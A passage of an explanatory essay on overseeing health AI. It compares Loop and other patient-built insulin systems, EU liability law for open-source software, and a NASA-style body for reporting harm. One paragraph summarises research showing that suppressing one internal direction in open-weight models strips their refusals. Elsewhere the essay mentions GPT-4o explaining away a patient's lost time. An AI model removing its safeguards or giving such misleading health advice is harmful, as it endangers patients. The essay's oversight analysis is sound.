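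Open models have often done worse than closed ones. *CLINIC* (2025), which tested the trustworthiness of health answers in many languages, found closed models such as GPT far better than specialised medical ones. In *HealMed* (2026), MedGemma-27B's average score on one set of biology and medical questions fell from 3.94 in English to 2.90 in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 stayed above 4 in both. Both models did at least as well in Chinese as in English. This is weak evidence against the idea that Wan got worse advice because she wrote in Chinese, since the test used newer models and measured the quality of answers, not whether a model would refuse to write a taper schedule. The scores also came from an AI judge, which may be less reliable in Zulu.

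A patient may have to choose between a model that outsiders can inspect thoroughly and one that gives better answers. Most patients should probably choose the one that gives better answers, and regulators should press the company behind it to give outsiders the access they lack.

### Insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes have shown that patients can build and check software that makes medical decisions. Their bodies make little or no insulin, so they have to take it, and too large a dose can cause a seizure or death. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, predicts glucose levels and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers.

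Patients and their relatives grew tired of waiting for companies to sell an automated insulin delivery system, and in 2013 they adopted the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting. They wrote three systems, OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop, and put the code on GitHub for anyone to read. All three were in use before the FDA approved the first commercial system in 2016. According to *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2021), when a user reports a fault, the volunteer developers fix and test the code, and other users try an experimental version before the general release. There is no helpline, and users have to build and update the app themselves.

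Anna McCollister, a consultant with type 1 diabetes, told MedTech Dive that she trusts Loop's error reporting more than a company's because nearly everyone involved is a patient or a relative with "skin in the game".

Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) later followed 558 new Loop users for six months in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*. The share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. Severe lows fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years, but this probably overstates the benefit. The earlier rate relied on participants' memories of the previous three months, while the researchers checked each event reported during the study. Some people may also have started Loop because their diabetes had recently been harder to control. The users were also unusually well off, with 70% of those who gave their income living in households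 that earned at least $100,000.

A randomised trial supports the main result. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 97 patients either to a version of AndroidAPS or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, the AndroidAPS group spent 14 percentage points more time in range, or over three hours more a day. Nobody had severe low blood sugar, but the AndroidAPS group had only 44 people, so by the 3/*n* rule the true share of users who would have an episode in 24 weeks could be as high as about 7%.

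*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, September 2026) reports similar glucose control in 143 young people on open systems and 55 on a commercial one, with one severe low in each group. Users have also tried features that companies didn't yet have permission to sell, such as eating without telling the system. The review *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people who did this for 12 weeks spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 69% for those who kept announcing meals. Dana Lewis, who co-wrote the review, helped create OpenAPS.

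In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient needed treatment for an insulin overdose. The patient had combined an illegally marketed sensor with an unauthorised dosing system. Two years later Braune and colleagues, with a panel of 44 health professionals and four legal experts, advised clinicians to support patients who choose open systems. AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers* notes that nine professional organisations endorsed the guidance but the leading Australian ones did not. Hejla and colleagues report that the main American and European diabetes associations now recommend this support.

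The FDA changed its position in January 2023, when it cleared a version of Loop from Tidepool, a nonprofit founded by the father of a girl with diabetes. Tidepool had hired some of the volunteers and moved their code into the kind of quality system that device makers must have. It says it carried out hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests. Its application also included data from people using the home-built app, so open code supplied evidence for the FDA's review but did not replace it.

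The precedent is weaker for chatbots than it looks. A programmer can read the rule that makes Loop suspend insulin when glucose drops, but nobody can find the rule that made GPT-4o explain away Wan's lost time by reading the model's billions of weights. Loop's users also get a new glucose reading every few minutes, so they can notice a bad decision quickly, whereas someone who has stopped an epilepsy drug may feel fine until they have a seizure.

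### Who answers for shared code

If a home-built insulin system had killed someone in Britain, it would have been hard to say who was liable. Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, examine each party's possible liability. A clinician who explains the risks honestly is unlikely to be negligent, though one who withholds supplies just to stop a patient building a system might be. Pump makers can cite their warnings. A court might struggle to determine which of many volunteers around the world produced the software, or whether any of them owed the user a duty of care. Users, who assemble the systems themselves, may have accepted at least part of the risk.

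No court had tested any of this by 2021. In practice, users seem to have borne most of the risk, though clinicians seem to have worried the most. *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025) describes a Canadian pharmacy still weighing liability against a patient's need for uninterrupted care.

Once a company sells the software, an injured patient would at least know whom to sue. For example, MedTech Dive reports that Deka obtained FDA clearance for Twiist, a system that uses Tidepool's Loop algorithm, and that Sequel sells it.

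The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals, the paragraphs that explain the law, posting such software in an open repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. Supplying it for a price does count, as does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

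Suppose volunteers in Lyon publish a free model that answers questions about epilepsy drugs. A company in Berlin builds it into a subscription app, and a user dies after following a schedule from the app. The company is liable for the defect, and the volunteers are not, even though they created it. If the company had bought the model from a small software firm, the family could claim against both. The company could recover its share from the firm unless it had waived that right in their contract, which the directive allows.

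If the user had downloaded the volunteers' model and run it at home, the family could not claim from anyone under the directive and would have to prove negligence under national law. The directive lets member states compensate victims through special schemes when nobody can be held liable, but it isn't clear that this covers harm from software the directive exempts. Countries could still set up such a scheme under their own law.

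Large companies probably can't qualify for the open-source exemption by giving models away. The directive covers free products if supplying them is part of a business, and software counts as open-source only if people can freely use, modify and redistribute it. MedGemma's licence has restrictions, and Google is a business. Someone who substantially modifies a commercial model and markets it also becomes a manufacturer. That seems fair, since the original developer can't control what others do to its weights.

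### Privacy, removed safeguards and unpaid reviewers

Publishing training data or incident records could expose patients' medical information, and that can't be undone. But most of the checks above don't need real records, since the charity can invent its cases. When a check does need real records, researchers can run their code where the records are held. OpenSAFELY, a platform in England, has run researchers' programs on tens of millions of patients' records since 2020 without giving them the records, and it publishes the programs.

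The stronger objection is that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing a single direction in the internal signals of each of 13 open models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Someone could use this to make a model write any taper schedule a user wants. No developer can recall downloaded copies the way OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from everybody in a day.

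This is a good reason not to publish every model, but a weak reason to stop outsiders from examining them. A company can give vetted testers access to the weights and old versions of a model on its own computers, and let them publish their findings. That would be enough for the experts in the Wan case. The public would lose the freedom to adapt the model, but that is a separate benefit from being able to check it.

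Openness also achieves little if nobody checks what is published. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the internet used for secure connections. The flaw had been in the public code for two years, and the project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Unpaid patients who check health AI will have the same trouble, particularly when they are ill. Tidepool had $6 million from two charities to take Loop through FDA review, according to MedTech Dive. Similar work on chatbots would also need funding, which could come from a levy on AI companies.

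### Who could collect reports of harm

Even a well-funded test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Reports from patients and doctors can reveal others if someone collects them.

Medical devices have a system for reporting injuries. Braune and colleagues explain that the manufacturer is often the first to hear of an injury and has to report it to the government. Users of open insulin systems can report to the FDA or its British counterpart themselves, but no manufacturer has a duty to do it for them. There is much the same gap in reporting for chatbots that aren't legally devices. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include deaths, to the European Commission's AI Office, but it doesn't require the office to publish the reports.

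The companies have the chat records, so they are best placed to find incidents, but they also have an incentive to interpret them in their own favor. The FDA has the expertise and its own reporting system, MedWatch, but has been reluctant to treat general chatbots as its responsibility. A third option is a body that doesn't regulate the industry, the role NASA plays in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, removed their names and published the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it.

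A similar body for health AI could take reports from patients, families and clinicians, and the law could require companies to forward the reports they receive. Each report should include the model version, the relevant messages and what happened to the person. The body should remove names before the patient representatives or outside researchers see the report. Reports about open-weight models would have to come from users and clinicians, because the developer never sees those conversations.

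Testers could use reports of injuries to decide what to test. Three similar reports about people stopping epilepsy drugs would be reason enough to rerun those conversations hundreds of times, provided the company had kept the version of the chatbot involved. The number of reports wouldn't give a failure rate, because a popular chatbot will attract more of them and many injuries will go unreported.
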